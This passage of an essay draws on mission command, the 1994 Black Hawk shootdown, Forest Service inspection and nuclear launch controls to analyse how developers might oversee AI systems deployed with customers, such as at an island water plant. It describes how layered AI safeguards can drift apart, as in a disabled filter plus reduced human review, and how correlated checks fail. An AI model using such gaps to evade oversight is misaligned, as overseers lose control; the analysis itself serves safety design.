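The rule-by-rule version handles a broken sensor badly. Suppose a listed pressure sensor fails during the outage and the crew fits an identical spare with a new serial number. The AI system is not allowed to read the spare until the safety group answers, so the plant has no early warning on that pipe for several days. Reading the spare would carry almost no risk, and under the purpose-based version the crew could connect it in minutes.

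The purpose-based version does worse if the valve controller on the storage tank fails. The team lets the AI system operate the valves because they do not dose chemicals and the town needs water. Nobody on the island has seen the warning about the faulty sensor. A level sensor then sticks, the AI system relies on its reading, and the tank drains. The team acted in good faith and stayed within its limits. The rules would have prevented the accident even if their drafters had never heard of the fault, because they forbade connecting the AI system to the valves.

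The instruction to stop a dosing pump that goes outside its range is what Kaufman called a preformed decision, a choice headquarters has already made for a class of situations. The team only has to recognise the situation, so it can act without contacting headquarters and with little judgement.

A sensible instruction for this plant would combine the two versions. It would let the team decide what the system may read, but forbid the system to operate any equipment until headquarters had tested it in that role. The shift leader would still have had to stop the pump on Tuesday. The company would still need the bigger tank or the second technician, and it should count that expense as part of the cost of the limit.

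### What an army needs before it can give such orders

Headquarters can write a statement of purpose in an afternoon, but the U.S. Army's manual also requires competence, mutual trust, shared understanding and a willingness to accept risk, which take much longer to build. Shared training gives people a common vocabulary and procedures, so an order can leave out what everyone already knows. Trust has to run in both directions because commanders delegate more to people whose judgement they have seen, and subordinates take more initiative when they expect support for a reasonable decision that turns out badly.

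The manual tells commanders to tolerate good-faith mistakes in training, before a unit goes into combat. A company could likewise rehearse an outage on a copy of the plant's software, where a shift leader can make the wrong choice and explain her reasons without harming anyone. The manual also says commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. If headquarters blamed a shift leader for a bad result even though she had stayed within her limits, the next leader would probably do nothing in an outage, or act and hide it.

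The US Army has found it easier to adopt the language of mission command than to meet its conditions. According to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend, then head of its training and doctrine command, said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". Some of the confusion came from the Army's own terminology. In *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, Stenson and Crisco (2019) explain that the Army had used the term for both a philosophy and one of its standard functions in war. The 2019 manual limited the term to an approach to command.

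New definitions could not resolve the charge of insincerity. Senior leaders acknowledged that years of mandatory training had left junior leaders with few chances to lead. An army that prescribes how its officers spend each week in barracks gives them little practice in making their own decisions. Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* cites Donald Vandergriff's view that *Auftragstaktik* was a "cultural philosophy" in Germany, not a doctrine of command and control. Another army can copy *Auftragstaktik* into a manual, but the Prussians needed most of a century to develop the habits behind it.

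AI field teams often lack that shared history. Most of the engineers whom OpenAI and Anthropic place with customers appear to be recent hires, and a reseller's staff may never have trained with the developer's safety group. The developer cannot assume that these people will interpret a statement of purpose as its own staff would.

### Where control should sit

Hill and Niemi (2017) raised a more basic objection in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, an article in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. They argued that the doctrine presumes decentralisation but gives officers no tools for deciding who should have control. In their reading, history shows no general advantage for either centralised or decentralised control. The Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple, both close infantry formations, worked because nobody inside them made independent decisions. Fast local decisions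 can also be bad. They give the example of General George Custer, who exercised mission command in his last battle, at the Little Bighorn. They add that outstanding judgement is rare, so an army that spreads decisions widely will give many of them to people with only average judgement.

Hill and Niemi would give each decision to the person who understands the situation best and can still decide in time. To identify that person, they would ask how fast events are moving and whether anyone can slow them, how complex the problem is, how difficult communication is, and what failure would mean strategically and politically. Speed, poor communications and local details that are hard to transmit favour control in the field, while serious consequences and difficult technical problems favour control from headquarters. The Apollo 13 astronauts, for example, relied on engineers on the ground to design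 an improvised air filter because they could not design it themselves.

The 2019 manual contains a partial reply. It defines mission command as decentralised execution "appropriate to the situation" and lists ten considerations for choosing the level of control, including risk, training, trust and legal or ethical ambiguity. A river crossing, in which many units must coordinate their movements, needs tighter control than the pursuit of a retreating enemy. Commanders must also identify the decisions they will not delegate. Neither the list nor Hill and Niemi's questions provide a way to weigh one consideration against another. At the island plant, the danger to the water supply is a reason for headquarters to make the decision, while the broken link is a reason to leave it to the plant.

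A better defence of mission command is that the person who understands the situation best may be out of reach. Hill and Niemi themselves accept that mission command is appropriate for units that have lost contact. Nobody can pass a decision to an expert at headquarters during an outage, so headquarters has to settle beforehand who will make it. The argument is then about which decisions headquarters should withhold from the field even when the field cannot reach it.

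In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, Galey (2026), a US Air Force major, recommends keeping a small, explicit list of decisions reserved for headquarters. The list would cover decisions that carry a high risk of escalation, use extremely scarce equipment or have irreversible strategic consequences. Anyone who wants to keep any other decision at headquarters would have to justify it. Galey warns that if planners treat every mission as uniquely sensitive, all decisions will move back up to headquarters.

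A safety policy can use the same test, with irreversible harm to people near the top of the list. But it should not copy the Army's preference for action when in doubt. US field regulations of 1941 called for harsher censure of inaction than of errors of judgement, because an enemy exploits delay. That reason does not apply to a dosing pump, and a shutdown may be easier to put right than poisoned water. When in doubt, field teams could still make changes they can undo, but hold back from any that could cause irreversible harm.

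### Armies prepare for broken links

US forces have given these questions more attention as they prepare for opponents who can jam or destroy their communications. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026) warns that constant observation and deadlier weapons leave less time for decisions. Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026) reports that, according to the guidance, recent wars produced a generation of units that rarely had to hide their electronic signals. The guidance also calls the Army's communications "overly reliant on vulnerable space-based links", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026). A unit may go silent on purpose to hide its signals, so headquarters cannot assume that a silent unit is in trouble.

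The Army is following both of van Creveld's approaches. To process more information, it is building Next Generation Command and Control, which brings data from separate systems into one shared layer. *The Army's Command-and-Control Reboot* (McFarlane, Ellis and Evans, 2026), a discussion of the programme, presents it as a revolution in how the Army makes decisions and communicates orders, but two of the participants are the programme's architects and have reason to praise it.

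Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want AI to condense the many reports going up to headquarters and return only short, relevant guidance to the field. They acknowledge that the extra visibility could tempt senior leaders to micromanage every tactical decision. That would weaken the habits units need when the link fails. Hostage and Broadwell (2014), in *Resilient Command and Control*, had already seen a similar effect in the Air Force, where years of reliable networks and high-level oversight had made some airmen less inclined to act independently.

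Offline software is an example of the second approach. In an exercise on 20–24 April 2026, Army maintenance units used a program called DISCOPS to process work orders and track parts during network outages. The program updated the central records once the connection returned. EIN Presswire's *Sustaining the Fight in the Dark*, a promotional account, reports that the units deployed on schedule. Repair orders are much easier to reconcile afterwards than conflicting decisions about the use of force.

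More broadly, Galey proposes sharing information as fully as possible and leaving most decisions to the people closest to the action. In the Battle of Britain, radar stations and observers gave all of the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command the same picture of incoming raids, and local sector stations decided when to launch their fighters and where to send them. This example is good evidence for local decisions while information is flowing, but weaker evidence for them during an outage, when teams do not know what has changed since their last update.

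Hostage and Broadwell deal with that gap through lost-communication protocols. If a control aircraft loses contact with the air operations centre for a set period, it takes over specified control tasks. It keeps to the current day's orders in a short outage, and can start on a series of pre-prepared orders if the outage lasts longer than a day. Units would organise themselves into larger forces only after days or weeks of isolation. The senior commander's authority stays in place throughout. Such protocols are a form of pre-delegation, which is authority granted in advance that takes effect only under stated conditions. Nuclear forces have faced the same question with far higher stakes. The protocols' main advantage is that both sides know what will happen after an hour of silence and after a day. They work only if units practise them, and in July 2026 Galey still considered the Air Force's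 principles of mission command "under-realized in practice".

### The shootdown of 14 April 1994

Field teams can also fail to coordinate when every radio is working. On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The helicopters carried British, French, Turkish and US officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. Everyone involved was working for Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurds in the region and enforced a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft.

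An AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large radar and a team of controllers, was in the air at the time. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the AWACS was responsible for warning and controlling the operation's aircraft, including the Black Hawks. Its crew knew that the helicopters were in the area, but the fighter pilots did not. The pilots picked up two radar contacts, tried to identify them electronically, and twice told the AWACS that they had failed. TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* reports that even then nobody told them about the Black Hawks. The pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Mi-24s and fired.

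The pilots had been sent to clear the zone of hostile aircraft and did not know that friendly helicopters were already inside it. Their daily flying order gave no details of the helicopter flight, and according to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, that is why the AWACS controller did not pass any on. Leaving such details out of the order was normal practice. According to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the operation's staff did not consider the helicopter unit part of the operation and had never set up a procedure for telling the air component about its flights.

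On the evening of 13 April the helicopters' commander telephoned the staff officer responsible and told him about the next day's mission, which a senior commander had specifically approved. The staff apparently did not try to pass the details to the AWACS or fighter units, and there was no established route for getting them to the crews in the air.

### Snook's explanation

Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, had been a victim of friendly fire. In his book *Friendly Fire*, he examined the pilots, the AWACS crew and the wider organisation separately, then concluded that practical drift connected them. His publisher, Princeton University Press, describes practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

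Planners write common rules for a dangerous situation in which every unit depends on the others. Most days are quieter, and some of the rules seem slow or pointless, so each unit adjusts them to its own work. Nothing goes wrong, because the units seldom depend on one another closely enough for the differences to matter. New arrivals learn the adjusted rules as the normal way to do the job. When the units suddenly depend on one another, each expects the others to follow the original rules, but the others have stopped doing so.

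The helicopters made frequent trips over Iraq that changed at short notice, so they fitted poorly into a flying order written the day before. They routinely entered the zone before the fighters had swept it. Their crews stayed on the radio frequency used outside the zone, while the fighters used a different one inside. The helicopters also transmitted a different identification code from the one the fighters were checking for. Each arrangement caused little trouble for the people who used it every day, but together they made two friendly helicopters look like intruders to pilots who could not talk to them.

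In both drift and mission command, people depart from written instructions for sensible local reasons. Under mission command, they know they are departing from an order and report it when they can, whereas people in a drifting organisation often no longer know they have departed from their instructions, so they don't report it.

Early public accounts emphasized individual mistakes more. US Deadly Events' *1994 — April 14, Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks* lists a *New York Times* report of July 1994 that the Pentagon had found "human failure", and another of June 1995 on an Air Force officer's acquittal. Snook's account allows for serious individual errors, since the pilots misidentified the helicopters and the controllers stayed silent, but replacing those people would not have put the Black Hawks into the flying order.

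His explanation is less useful for predicting accidents. All organisations adapt their rules, and most adaptations do no harm, so finding drift does not show that an accident is coming. Headquarters should look for drift first where one unit relies on another to have followed a rule.

### Signs that could have revealed the drift

The first sign was a mismatch on paper between the AWACS's responsibility for the Black Hawks and the daily flying order, which did not give their details. Anyone could have found it on an ordinary day by comparing the two, much as the London Committee compared guns shipped with furs received.

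The phone call on 13 April was another sign, because a commander who has to call a colleague personally about a routine flight is making up for a missing procedure. Such workarounds usually solve the immediate problem and are easy to praise as good teamwork, so the people involved have little reason to report them.

A simple trial would have exposed the mismatched identification codes. A fighter could have tried to identify a Black Hawk inside the zone on a day when both crews knew about each other, and the check would have failed harmlessly. But in 1993 Sheila Widnall, the Air Force Secretary, had written of such missions that "pre-mission briefings are sufficient" and that they had not required special training programmes. Eflein opens *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* with her statement and calls it fatally inaccurate. Even when a briefing has told each crew its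 own part, it takes a joint exercise to show that the crews are on different frequencies.

Inspectors who visited one unit at a time could easily have missed all this, because each unit's practice made sense by itself. To notice it, they would have had to follow a single helicopter flight through every office and cockpit that dealt with it.

The safety stack around an AI model, meaning the developer's classifiers, monitoring and other safeguards, can drift apart in the same way. Suppose engineers at a chemicals company switch off a filter that keeps blocking ordinary questions about solvents, which they consider safe because reviewers read every answer before it goes out. Six months later, the reviewers cut their checks to one answer in fifty because they believe the filter catches anything dangerous. An auditor who visited either team alone would find its decision reasonable, but a harmless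 test request that the safeguards should stop would probably get past both.

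## The US Forest Service: manuals, diaries, inspection and transfers

Rangers in the US Forest Service had ample opportunity for practical drift because they ran remote districts. The Service's land covered 60 million acres in 1905 and has since grown to 191 million (Apple, 2000, *Evolution of the Forest Service Toward a Learning Organization*). Yet by the 1950s the Service had a reputation as one of the best-managed agencies in the US government.

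In *The Forest Ranger*, Kaufman (1960) asked what held the Forest Service together. Fleischman, in *Administrative Behavior in Forest Governance Reform in India*, points out that Kaufman reported spending only one week in each of his five rangers' districts. Kaufman set aside whether the Service's policies were wise, because field staff can carry out a bad policy exactly or ruin a good one by ignoring it.

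### What pulled the rangers apart

A ranger was an executive, a planner and a woodsman. He fought fires, managed commercial use of the forest and provided for visitors. Kaufman identified five forces that could turn a ranger's district into a small agency of its own.

Internal communication was difficult, so a ranger might not know what his superiors wanted. He spent his days with a small crew, whose habits could come to matter more to him than instructions from a distant office. He might also start to put local people's wishes ahead of the Service's. He could follow his own preferences too, for example by building trails and neglecting paperwork he disliked. Official doctrine favoured decentralisation, so a ranger who acted independently could claim to be following it.

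Most of these forces also affect an engineer whom an AI developer places with a customer. She sees the customer's staff every day and the developer's safety group far less often.

### Decisions made in advance

The Service's first control was the preformed decision, an instruction that headquarters wrote in advance for a situation that experience had shown was likely to recur. These instructions authorised, directed or forbade a ranger to act.

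A ranger needed clearance for certain decisions, which meant sending a proposal up the hierarchy and waiting for approval. Budgets and work plans were less conspicuous but affected every working day. They set how much money and time each kind of work would get, so a ranger who preferred trail work to grazing inspections had few spare days for extra trail work.

Fires often move too fast for rangers to wait for clearance. In August 1910, fires in the northern Rockies burned three million acres in two days and killed 87 people. Koontz and Jenkins, in *Professionalism versus Politics*, trace the agency's "10:00 a.m." policy to that disaster. The policy required crews to put out any wildfire by ten o'clock the next morning. A ranger who saw smoke did not have to contact anyone first or judge whether the fire might benefit the forest.

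### Checking what rangers had done

Rangers could still ignore a preformed decision, so the Service collected information about them, partly from the reports they filed and the official diaries they kept. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *Discover History*, staff had to keep a daily record during the agency's first decades, and the surviving diaries cover grazing, forestry practices, transport and construction. The Service has published one man's diaries for 1926 to 1962 as a 383-page volume, *Arnold R. "Barney" Standing Diaries* (Standing, 2011).

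The London Committee of the Hudson's Bay Company could compare the guns it sent out with the furs it received, but a ledger of goods shows little about how people spend their time. A Forest Service ranger's diary could show that the ranger had not visited a stretch of grazing land since spring, even if no money was missing.

Kaufman also saw a means of detection in the overhead services that higher offices supplied to the districts. An office that handles a ranger's accounts, for instance, can see what he has been buying. Members of the public could appeal a ranger's decision, which gave his superiors information he had not selected.

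Inspectors checked conditions on the ground. An early guide, the U.S. Forest Service's *Outline Used for Forest Inspections*, acknowledges that higher offices could not inspect every forest in detail each year, so each forest's supervisor or his deputy had to inspect every ranger district at least once a year.

The Service also regularly moved rangers between districts. Transfers gave them wider experience and loosened their ties to local people, and each new ranger could see the condition in which his predecessor had left the district. An early manual set sanctions for proven misconduct, from reprimands to demotion and removal.

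### Rangers who wanted to conform

The Service also looked for men with the will and skill to carry out its instructions, and trained them further after they joined. Gifford Pinchot, its first chief, personally recruited foresters from Yale. Later rangers came from fairly few forestry schools, and Fleischman reports that Kaufman considered this common education a major source of the Service's unity.

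Transfers also made the Service the main constant in a ranger's life, because a man who moved every few years had few lasting ties outside work. As Apple summarises it, rangers felt they had a great deal of discretion, while the organisation had shaped most of what they chose to do.

Kaufman knew that this could look like manipulation. Resources magazine printed his answer, an extract from the book, in *passages a thousand years into the future*. He wrote that what people call control of the mind is, from another standpoint, "also termed morality", and gave conscience, honour and devotion to duty as examples. He added that no scandal had ever touched the Service, although fraud had plagued the government's forest programme for much of the late nineteenth century. That record is good evidence against theft and bribery, but weaker evidence against favours to an industry that rangers had learned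 to regard as part of good forestry.

### One timber sale through all three layers

An invented example shows how the layers worked together. A sawmill owner asks a ranger for 80,000 board feet of pine from a slope above a stream. The ranger can approve sales of up to 50,000 board feet on his own authority, and the manual forbids cutting close to streams. The mill employs several of the ranger's neighbours and will lay them off before winter if it runs short of logs.

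Under the preformed decisions, the ranger sends the sale to his supervisor for clearance because it is too large for him to approve, and he leaves the trees by the stream out of the proposal. He could get around both rules by splitting the sale into two of 40,000 board feet, approving them three weeks apart, and marking trees down to the water, but this would leave traces in several places.

| Source of evidence | Who supplies it | What it could reveal |
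|---|---|---|
| Official diary | The ranger | Four days spent marking trees on one slope |
| Timber reports | The ranger | Two sales to the same mill within a month |
| Accounts | A clerk at the supervisor's office | Two payments from the same mill |
| Inspection | The supervisor or his deputy | Stumps beside the stream |
| Appeal | The owner of a rival mill | A sale that he had no chance to bid for |
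| Transfer | The next ranger | A bare stream bank that the files do not explain |

The third layer makes him unlikely to try. He learned at forestry school that cutting to the water's edge washes soil into the stream, and he would be ashamed if a colleague saw it. He also hopes to be promoted by a supervisor who had the same training.

Concealment is hard because the ranger controls only the first two sources. He can leave the four days out of his diary, but then he must invent other work for them, and an inspector may ask to see it. If the clerk, the supervisor, the rival and the next ranger each had an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing the breach, all four would miss it 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴), so the chance that at least one noticed would be about three in four.

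The hardest assumption to meet in that calculation is that the checks are independent. If the supervisor inspects the district by reading the diary in the ranger's office, and the next ranger trusts the files, two of the four checks rely on the ranger's own account. Likewise, if an auditor, a safety reviewer and a manager at the island plant all relied on a log that the shift leader could edit, their three approvals would rest on the same piece of evidence.

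### What uniformity cost

When every district follows the same rule, a mistake in the rule affects all of them. The 10:00 a.m. policy reduced tree losses in the short run, but dead wood and undergrowth built up where fires would otherwise have cleared them. Koontz and Jenkins describe this fuel and the growing number of people living near forests as causes of the large wildfires that now dominate the agency's work. Between 1998 and 2015, the Service's fire staff grew from 5,700 to more than 12,000, while its land management staff fell from 18,000 to fewer than 11,000. A ranger who disobeyed and let some fires burn might have given headquarters a useful comparison, but the Service's controls were meant to prevent such disobedience.

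Timber caused a similar problem. Demand rose sharply during and after the Second World War, and the Service met it with clear-cutting and heavier machinery. When visitors objected, its staff tried to persuade them that the experts knew best. Critics then turned to Congress, which passed a series of environmental laws in the 1970s, and to the courts, where the number of cases against the agency rose sevenfold in 15 years. In 1989 a court ruling on the northern spotted owl stopped logging across millions of acres of its habitat. Although the Service was famous for obedience within its own ranks, the courts found that it had failed to follow two of the environmental laws Congress had passed.

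The values rangers had learned in training probably slowed the change. Twight and his colleagues concluded from a 1981 national survey of Forest Service employees that career staff shared the attitudes of people who used the forests' resources and disagreed strongly with environmentalists. The new laws led the Service to hire biologists, hydrologists and planners, and by 1981 timber specialists were in the minority. This broadened the Service's expertise but weakened its unity. By 2009, after years of conflicting demands and tight budgets, it ranked 206th of 216 federal agencies for employee satisfaction.

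Kaufman warned in 1960 that an organisation so unified and well adapted to its surroundings would have trouble with social change. He returned to the point in the early 1990s, when the Service invited him to give an update on the book. *Kaufman's Paradox* (Iverson, 2017) quotes him as saying that the agency's managerial success "seemed to contain the seeds of its own ultimate undoing". Kaufman had expected this conclusion to cause outrage, but for years readers focused on the agency's high morale and good performance. Iverson, who worked for the Service as an economist for 29 years, says it buried the speech and changed nothing.

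### Fleischman's criticism and Kaufman's reply

Fleischman (2017), in *Questioning Kaufman*, went further and disputed Kaufman's explanation for the Service's good results in the 1950s. He argued that they came from the interplay between the Service's structure and its political context, which Kaufman had ignored. By context he meant mainly the agency's supporters and what they wanted from it. He compared Kaufman's Service with two similarly structured organisations that had poorer results, today's Forest Service and India's forest departments, and attributed the poorer results of both to politics. He held that political coalitions influence how an agency carries out its policies in ways that changing its laws or formal structure could not.

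Timber politics show how this could have worked in the United States. Members of Congress funded timber sales, the industry backed those members for re-election, and local voters had steady jobs in the woods. Under a 1908 law, the Service also gave a quarter of its timber revenue to the states for county roads and schools. A ranger who met his timber targets therefore pleased both headquarters and his neighbours. The stream rule in the invented example sets the two against each other, but much of a real ranger's timber work would not have. If Fleischman is right, the loyalty of Kaufman's rangers was tested less than the list of five forces suggests.

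His fieldwork in the Indian state of Maharashtra in 2010, which he presented as preliminary, provides a contrast. On paper, the state's forest department was stricter than the Forest Service Kaufman described. It trained officers in its own institutes, where senior foresters did most of the teaching, and ten-year working plans prescribed where to fell and replant. But forest guards, the lowest rank, lived among villagers who might depend on taking wood illegally. A senior official told Fleischman that the guards did not communicate with their superiors. The department's plans recorded widespread failure to regrow the forest, but it treated them as internal documents, so outsiders could not use them to demand a correction.

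Transfers also worked differently in India. Moving US rangers protected them from local pressure, whereas the threat of a move exposed Indian officials to political pressure. Earlier research had found that politicians controlled civil servants mainly by manipulating their postings, and that senior officials stayed in a post for less than a year on average. A 2005 state law limited transfers in Maharashtra, and officials there came to expect three years in a post. Most liked the change, though senior officers worried that it made subordinates harder to discipline.

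In the same issue of the journal, Kaufman (2017) replied in *Let's Look Again* that he had set out only to show how an organisation influences the people at its lowest level, not to evaluate its policies. He denied having left politics out altogether. The first part of his book covered political pressures on the Service, including Pinchot's manoeuvres to place it in the Department of Agriculture rather than the Department of the Interior, where the timber industry had more influence. He also pointed to his warning about the hazards of managerial success.

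The reply deals fairly with the charge that he ignored politics, but it does not answer the comparison. If organisations with similar controls get much worse results, the controls cannot be a sufficient explanation, however narrow the original question was. Fleischman's comparison is also limited, because the United States and India differ in far more than their political coalitions. His Indian fieldwork shows that the same control can serve different interests, but it does not show that controls matter little.

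### How much of the explanation survives

All five of Kaufman's rangers worked under the same set of controls, so his study could not show how much diaries, inspections and training each contributed. A week in each district also gave him little time to find out what a ranger preferred to hide. Christopher Leman interviewed the rangers of the same five districts in 1981 and 1982 for *The Forest Ranger Revisited*, but he was studying how the Service had changed since the 1950s. According to Fleischman, nobody before his own study had tested whether Kaufman's explanation was adequate or held elsewhere.

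Koontz (2007), in *Federal and state public forest administration in the new millennium*, surveyed line officers in 48 state forest agencies and analysed state forest laws. State officers faced different legal constraints from federal officers and dealt with citizens differently. These differences left state officers freer to decide on professional grounds, but did not encourage their agencies to consider the public's views. So the kind of professional discretion Kaufman admired can persist where the law leaves room for it, and so can the disregard for outsiders' views that got the Forest Service into trouble. The survey measured officers' circumstances and perceptions, so it does not show whether they obeyed their headquarters.

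Research from India also supports professional pride as an explanation. In *Understanding India's forest bureaucracy*, a review of research, Fleischman (2016) links innovation and excellent implementation to foresters' desire to show that they are good at their work. He traces many failures to outside direction or to internal arrangements poorly suited to the problem. Kaufman's account of how the controls work is therefore better supported than his claim that they held the Service together.

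An AI developer could adopt much of the system for its own engineers. It could make their decisions about permissions in advance, compare their logs with the client's records, and move the engineers between clients before they start to think like the client's staff. With each move, it would lose some local knowledge, such as which sensors at a plant tend to stick. The developer can also impose rules and record-keeping on a reseller or consultancy by contract. Winning a consultant's loyalty is harder, because their training, colleagues and promotion prospects are all at another firm.

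The developer should also be careful about treating a field team's compliance with the safety policy as proof that the system works when both client and developer profit from it. Such a team is like a ranger meeting his timber targets. An auditor would learn more by checking whether the team still followed the policy when it delayed a launch or cost the client money.

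## Nuclear weapons: locks, two-person rules and authority granted in advance

Nuclear forces depend mainly on controls that act before or during the decision, because an inspection after an unauthorised explosion would come too late to prevent the harm. The Forest Service, by contrast, could detect a bad timber sale by inspecting the stumps and discipline the ranger afterwards. Nuclear controls include physical locks and standing orders for when contact with headquarters is lost.

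### Always and never

Political leaders want nuclear weapons to work every time a legitimate authority orders their use, and never at any other time. Peter Feaver, a political scientist and author of *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on civilian control of the US arsenal, called this the always/never dilemma. The "always" comes from deterrence, because strategists usually assume that a threat to retaliate is credible only if retaliation would follow even a surprise attack, as War on the Rocks explains. The "never" covers accidents and unauthorized use. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan writes that the US military commands "have been asked to do the impossible".

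The two demands conflict because many safeguards against one failure make the other more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching without an order and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to carry out a valid one. Adding a second officer with the same error rates, who errs independently, lowers one risk and raises the other, depending on the rule.

| Rule | Launch without an order | No launch after a valid order |
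|---|---|---|
| One officer acts alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Both officers must act | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Either officer can act | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |

Some improvements, such as better training, reduce both risks. Once an organisation has made them, it has to decide which risk it would rather accept.

### What a lock adds to a rule

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm until someone enters the right code, which higher command keeps and sends with the order to use the weapon.

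The United States adopted these locks because of its weapons in Europe. By 1960 it had placed many of them with allied forces, who would deliver them in a war. American troops were supposed to keep custody until then, but members of Congress who toured the bases found allied aircraft on alert, loaded with American bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. The United States could then keep the weapons close to the front without relying on one sentry or an ally's pilots. However, the code would have to reach the forces holding the weapons in the middle of a war.

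A rule works only on people who know it and are willing to follow it, while a lock also stops thieves, mutineers and officers who have misunderstood their orders. But an officer can set aside a rule that plainly does not fit the situation, and cannot do the same with a lock. Locks also need upkeep. Air and Space Forces Magazine reports that the missile wing at Minot, North Dakota, changes the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles every year. Crews have to visit the launch sites, and the work needs extra guards and can take up to 20 hours.

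### The dispute over the zeros

A lock does not restrain anyone who already has the code. Before an American missile crew could launch, a panel in its underground launch centre had to be set to an eight-digit code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, claimed that the code was 00000000 from 1962 to 1977 and that every crew knew it.

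The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the nuclear missile launch code had ever been "00000000". The military answered that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014).

Blair (2015) replied with extracts from the technical manuals. According to the 1973 manual, the code switches stand at eight zeros "under normal conditions". A launch is not a normal condition, so that sentence alone does not contradict the Air Force. The launch checklist is better evidence for Blair, because it included a step for turning a switch that unlocked the missiles but no step for entering a code. A March 1978 checklist added the code step.

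Blair also quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, for 1977. According to that history, the command needed to end each launch centre's ability to launch independently by "removing the launch enable code" from the centre. The passage does not give the digits, but if the code was already in the centre, the crew could have unlocked the missiles without hearing from higher command, whether the code was eight zeros or a random number.

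If Blair is right about the zeros, the Air Force installed a central lock and then made it useless, perhaps because a code known to everyone could not get lost in a war. The Air Force has not withdrawn its denial, and Blair's documents support his claim without settling it. They are stronger evidence of what changed in 1977. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer nap on duty. To compensate for having one fewer officer awake, it introduced a code that came only with the launch order. Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules, and that the Air Force had ignored it. That would be a clear case of practical drift, to which headquarters responded by changing the equipment.

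The administrator password at the island plant has the same weakness, because the shift leader knows it.

### Two people and what they share

The napping officers broke the two-person rule. It requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone is near a nuclear weapon or its controls, so that each can notice and stop a wrong act by the other.

The table's figure of one in a million holds only if the two officers err independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a forged message or a faulty display deceives both at once. The chance of a launch without a valid order is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Adding a third officer who reads the same display would hardly reduce that chance.

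In July 2008 three members of a Minuteman launch crew at Minot fell asleep in a rest area while they had classified code devices with them. Nobody was about to launch a missile, but Air and Space Forces Magazine reports that all three lost their certification and that the Air Force also sanctioned six other officers, including two squadron commanders. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command, which now runs the missiles, says that "there are no single points of failure" anywhere in the Minuteman system. That may be true of the hardware, but the three crew members failed at the same time, probably because they were all tired.

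Rank can also weaken the check if the second person is a subordinate who would suffer for refusing. A second signature at the island plant would add little protection if it came from an operator whose shifts the leader assigns, or from someone who had read only the AI system's summary of the fault. The town's water engineer would be a better choice because he has a different employer and could take his own sample.

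### Eisenhower's instructions

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, as CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* explains. In the 1950s, a Soviet attack could have killed the president or cut his communications before he gave an order, so President Eisenhower granted others the authority in advance, which is called pre-delegation.

President Eisenhower began with air defence, approving instructions in the mid-1950s for using nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States (Burr, 2001). A basic policy paper of the time, NSC 5602/1, reserved to the president the decision on what to authorise in advance (Wellerstein, 2020, *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*). A draft authorisation from February 1957 added that commanders could use only the weapons they needed, and only against military targets that made them necessary, and that they had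 to tell the president immediately (The President and the Bomb, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*).

Eisenhower approved broader instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The National Security Archive (2001) published the text, which gave senior military commanders and the Secretary of Defense authority to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* describes the most likely case as a nuclear attack on the United States after which "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and defence officials. The newspaper also reports that the documents suggest Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions in force.

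Officials worried most that a commander would act too soon. According to the National Security Archive's reading of the declassified papers, presidents would accept almost automatic use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances. The difference makes some sense, because a commander has only minutes to stop a bomber and is firing at an aircraft, whereas a strike on Soviet territory could begin a general nuclear war. But US plans called for thousands of air-defence nuclear weapons, and a later National Security Archive posting (2010) says that pre-delegation made their deployment potentially dangerous.

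In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Bundy noted that the communications failure could be at either end of the line. A commander could therefore infer very little from silence, because a broken transmitter at his own base would produce the same silence as the destruction of Washington.

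### The British letters of last resort

Britain deals with the same gap by having the prime minister decide in advance. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. The letter is kept in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only if an attack has destroyed the government and nobody with authority to give orders is left. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

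The letters' contents are secret, but by most public accounts the options include retaliating, holding back, putting the submarine under an ally's command and leaving the choice to the commander. Unless the prime minister chooses the last of these, the commander does not have to decide whether to retaliate. This is the main difference from Eisenhower's instructions, under which an American commander with pre-delegated authority would have had to judge both whether the conditions were met and how to respond.

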